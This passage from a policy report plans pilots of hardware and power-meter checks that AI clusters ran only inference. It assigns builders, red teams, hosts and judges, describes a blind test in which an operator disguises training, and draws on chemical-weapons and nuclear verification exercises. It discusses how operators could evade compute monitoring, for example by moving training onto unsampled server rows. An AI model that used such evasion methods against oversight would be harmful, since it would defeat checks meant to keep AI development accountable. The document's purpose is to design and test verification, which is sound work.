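| Funder | A donor advised by Longview (ARIA) | DARPA (Department of Energy) | Each government for its own team, Switzerland for the site (several foundations) |

**The early prototype** would test whether a power meter and network taps can show that one rack ran only inference for a week. The results have to convince the engineers building it and whoever might pay for the next version. The rack would run public models, so there would be few secrets to protect and hardly anyone would have a reason to refuse.

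Speed matters most here, so the builder can also run the site. Amodo's engineers could move a sensor on their own rack and test it the same day. The University of Bristol's Isambard, a national supercomputer, would provide more realistic workloads, but its operators could not let a small firm rewire it every week.

Doctoral students could make the first attacks cheaply. Bristol is a good place to recruit them because one of its researchers, Oliver Marks, helped Baker and colleagues analyse recomputation and power sensors. AISI would write the test plan and judge the result, a role close to the outside review that Milton has asked it to carry out. If AISI would rather make the attacks itself, others should judge them, such as the Oxford researchers who study verification. A charity is the best funder because it can decide within months.

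**The hard attack** would help the US government and its allies decide whether to rely on a system. The system might have to check a claim that no training took place on a cluster in the past month, even if a state was helping the operator hide training. The secrets now include the attackers' methods and perhaps unknown flaws in commercial chips. American security officials would probably refuse a site without guarded rooms, which rules out most campuses and neutral countries. The results are not meant for the Chinese government, so its distrust of weapons laboratories matters less.

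The attacker's role is the hardest to fill. Sandia knows how people tamper with equipment, and the NSA could lend specialists in breaking into networks. Oak Ridge would be a good site because it runs supercomputers and has experience comparing outside signals with declared activities. Holding the pilot there would also keep the operator separate from the attackers. The builder should be a firm whose system has already survived a weaker attack. Lucid is a likely candidate if its European testbed goes well.

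The judge has to read classified attack logs, so the National Academies could appoint a small panel of experts with security clearance. RAND understands the threat well, but its researchers proposed some of the methods under attack and might hope those methods survive. DARPA and the NSA both belong to the Pentagon, so the panel should control the red team's budget.

Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to let the public examine some parts of a verification system while keeping others secret, so that a cheat cannot be sure what to evade. That could work well here, but in a joint trial the other side might reasonably suspect that a secret part was a backdoor.

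**The trial for Washington and Beijing** should test a more modest claim, such as "this section of the machine only ran a public model this week and did not train one". Each government would probably refuse to accept the other's laboratories, AI institutes and chip makers as judges, so the site should be chosen first. ETH Zurich's Alps supercomputer is the best neutral option, and running the public model Apertus on it would keep company secrets out of the trial.

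Baker and colleagues point out that a prover may more easily trust a third-party verifier not to steal information or damage equipment. But such a verifier could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. On Alps, the two governments could remain the verifiers while the Swiss guarded the machine. Baker and colleagues suggest another compromise, a national verification office that employs citizens of other countries to interview staff.

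The trial could build on the blind test suggested for the Geneva summit by adding disguised training:

1. The Swiss operator secretly draws lots to decide which of 60 four-hour sessions will include training. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the schedule, so that it cannot change the schedule later.
2. An American team runs the sessions and disguises the training. Chinese experts read the meters and write down their guesses.
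3. The operator reveals the schedule, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint and count the mistakes.
4. The teams change places and repeat the test with a new schedule.

Each half would take ten days of machine time. If the experts made no mistakes in 60 sessions, their true error rate against those disguises would probably be below 5 per cent. The judges would have little to do except count and report any disagreement, so it would matter less whether both sides trust them.

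A state that might want to cheat later has reason to hide its best methods of disguise, so a good score against the other side's team could be misleading. Each government should also run the test at home, with its own attackers trying to fool its own experts, because those attackers would have no reason to hold back.

Official support is essential in China. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, says that approval from the top of the Chinese government matters even if a dialogue begins with limited topics. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thinks arms control is not yet a suitable framework for AI and prefers to discuss standards and guidelines. The organisers could therefore accurately describe the pilot as an exercise in measuring power use, which officials could approve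 without committing themselves to a treaty.

### From pilot to red team to factory

Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the equipment first, then putting it through world-class red-teaming, and only then manufacturing and adopting it. They recommend this order because the organisations needed for the later stages have little time to spare.

Suppose engineers produce ten designs, two of them sound, and a student red team passes 90 per cent of sound designs and 60 per cent of unsound ones. On average, the students send 6.6 designs to the experts. If an expert attack takes six months, this screening saves the experts about 20 months of work. The students also reject a sound design about once in every five such batches, so builders need a chance to appeal.

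Small engineering firms should lead the pilots because they can change a design quickly. Baker and colleagues also suggest voluntary commitments by companies and collaborations with AI institutes, which could provide larger clusters and outside reviewers.

For the red-teaming, they suggest intelligence agencies or an international competition run by NIST. An intelligence agency is the better leader if the audience is its own government. NIST has experience running open competitions. In 1997 it invited designs for a new encryption standard, cryptographers from many countries attacked the entries in public, and a Belgian design won. NIST's reputation suffered later, when it withdrew a random number generator after press reports that the NSA had weakened it. For equipment that China and the United States would share, NIST could therefore organise the American half of a competition, but it should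 not be the only judge.

A company that makes instruments or chips should lead manufacturing because, unlike a startup or a spy agency, it knows how to produce 100,000 reliable units. For shared equipment, each country could have its own factory build units from the same design and let the other country take apart a random sample.

The stages cannot be completely separate. When an attack succeeds, the builder has to revise the design, and IFP expects that a complete verifiable data centre will take a series of pilots. Chip makers also fix their designs long before they sell a chip, so if they joined only after the red-teaming, a new security feature could miss a whole generation of hardware. They should advise from the start, but nobody should order large quantities until the red-teaming is finished. For meters and taps, which engineers can add to existing data centres, finishing each stage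 before starting the next causes much less delay.

### Practice inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention

A pilot can have more than one host. In the late 1980s, governments in Geneva were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons that would include "challenge inspections". Any member would be able to request an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, even at a nuclear weapons site, and the other country could not refuse. Nobody knew whether a country could admit inspectors to such places and still keep its secrets.

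Britain held six practice inspections at its own government sites over two years, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. It shared what it had learned before the series ended, when another minister presented a paper on the work in Geneva in June 1989 (Hansard, 1989). The full analysis, the United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), followed in July 1990.

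*Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) explains that in the early inspections, inspectors had to argue for every small increase in access, and sometimes won entry to a building only to find it empty. This made them more suspicious and demanding. Cooper, who advised the British delegation, describes the solution, called random selective access. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could choose any 20 per cent of the visible bunkers in a secure area. Staff covered sensitive features before the inspectors went in, and the inspectors checked that nobody carried anything out. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided a building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20 per cent of them.

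Cooper thought that this free choice practically ruled out hidden chemical weapons, but that depends on how many zones contain them. If the inspectors choose 8 of 40 zones at random and only one contains something illegal, they have a 20 per cent chance of choosing it. With five such zones, the chance of finding at least one is 69 per cent, and with ten it is 92 per cent. The method is therefore much better at finding large violations than small ones.

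Checking only a sample could suit AI quite well, because a large training run occupies many racks at once. But an operator can move a computing job much faster than a chemical shell. If the verifier chose 8 of 40 rows of servers and then installed meters, the operator could train on the other 32. It would be better to put a sealed recorder on every row and let the verifier choose afterwards which eight recordings to open. By then the operator could not move the work, and 80 per cent of the recordings would stay secret.

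Cooper also recommends that hosts decide in advance the minimum they have to hide at each site. They can begin with a more restrictive offer and gradually relax it. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the British official John Walker adds that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. He advises hosts to meet the inspectors twice a day and to look up answers rather than guess. Hosts should not be too eager, though, because inspectors suspected that they were being steered when hosts were very helpful. Inspectors should not let the use of equipment dominate the inspection, a mistake that an AI verifier with many meters could easily make.

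Other countries ran their own trials and sent the results to Geneva. West Germany inspected a chemical plant in February 1989, using a shared working paper on how to conduct such trials (report to the Conference on Disarmament, 1989). The conference's documents for 1990 include reports from Egypt and France. The Czech and Slovak Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility* (1990) covered a more sensitive site. Britain and Germany then held two joint practice inspections, which they reported in February 1991. Britain reported on civilian chemical plants that June, according to CBW Events' document catalogue, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

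The trials influenced the finished convention, which countries began to sign in 1993 and which includes random selective access among the measures a host can use to protect its secrets. But all the trials that Tucker reviewed used teams of only about ten people, and Tucker warns that a real inspection of a large site could need many more. The trials also showed governments how to run an inspection but could not make them willing to request one. In the convention's first five years, no country requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations.

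AI institutes could copy the method next year. They would agree on a short test plan, run it in data centres at home and publish the results in the same format, including the failures. Inspectors would not need visas or export licences to visit a rival country. However, they may be too lenient with their own country. Britain's joint inspections with Germany suggest that institutes could address this by inviting inspectors from a friendly country for the second round and from a less friendly one later.

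### The Quad partnership

The United States and Britain, which have nuclear weapons, formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership in 2015 with Norway and Sweden, which do not. The four countries plan each exercise together and have used more than one country's sites.

The partners spent two years preparing their first large exercise, LETTERPRESS. It took place in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons store in England. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the players followed imaginary warheads from removal from service to delivery for dismantlement. They also checked warheads that were to remain in service, and tested ways to confirm that the site had declared everything it held. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the four countries then divided their research into verification strategies and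 technologies.

A later exercise at Sandia involved about 40 people and a facility that the laboratory no longer used daily. According to DSA, Norway's radiation safety authority, the exercise added continuous monitoring to check that nobody was secretly making or maintaining weapons between visits. This is closer to checking the inference-only claim than a single inspection is, because the verifier has to know what happened throughout a period. The choice of building is also worth copying, because a disused hall gave foreign visitors a realistic site with fewer current secrets to see.

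*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a multinational verification body worked in the exercise, and that states with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute. However, the paper comes from the partnership that ran the exercise, and the role-players were from friendly countries and had no real warhead to hide.

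An AI version could bring together the United States, China and two countries that do not build frontier models, such as Switzerland and Singapore. Each exercise would take place in a different country, so no government would have to accept another as the permanent host. The members would take turns as prover and verifier. The group should hold an exercise at least once a year to keep up with changes in AI hardware.

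### Early signs of a wrong choice

Even a careful funder may choose badly. A few signs can appear early enough to change an institution before the money runs out.

One warning sign is a publication date that keeps moving. A delay of a few weeks to repair a dangerous flaw is reasonable, but the host should be able to say what the flaw is and who is repairing it. If the host says only that the report is "under review", the funder should ask for the reviewer's name and a final date. The funder should also require the host to publish something small in the first two months, such as the test plan, because a host that can't approve that in time is unlikely to approve a report of a successful attack.

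The host may also refuse the red team access. The red team should log every access request, the host's answer and how long the host took to give it. The report should list each refused attack as untested, never as a pass. If the host refused eight of 20 planned attacks and the other 12 failed, the statement "no attack succeeded" would be true but misleading. If the refused attacks include those a cheating state would most likely use, the funder should move the test to another site.

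If a government sends only observers to a joint trial, it may just have no budget, or its engineers may be waiting for a licence, so the organisers should offer it a specific job, such as bringing its own meter. If it declines and also will not sign the test plan, it probably does not intend to be bound by the result. The funder should then stop paying for the features meant to persuade that government and run a cheaper national pilot with a better red team.

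A less obvious warning sign is that the claim becomes easier to verify during the trial. A host might first claim that "this cluster ran only inference" and later propose to check only that nobody moved the chips. The smaller claim may still be worth testing, but the judge should record the change and the reason for it. The people who needed to believe the original claim should then decide whether the new one is useful to them.
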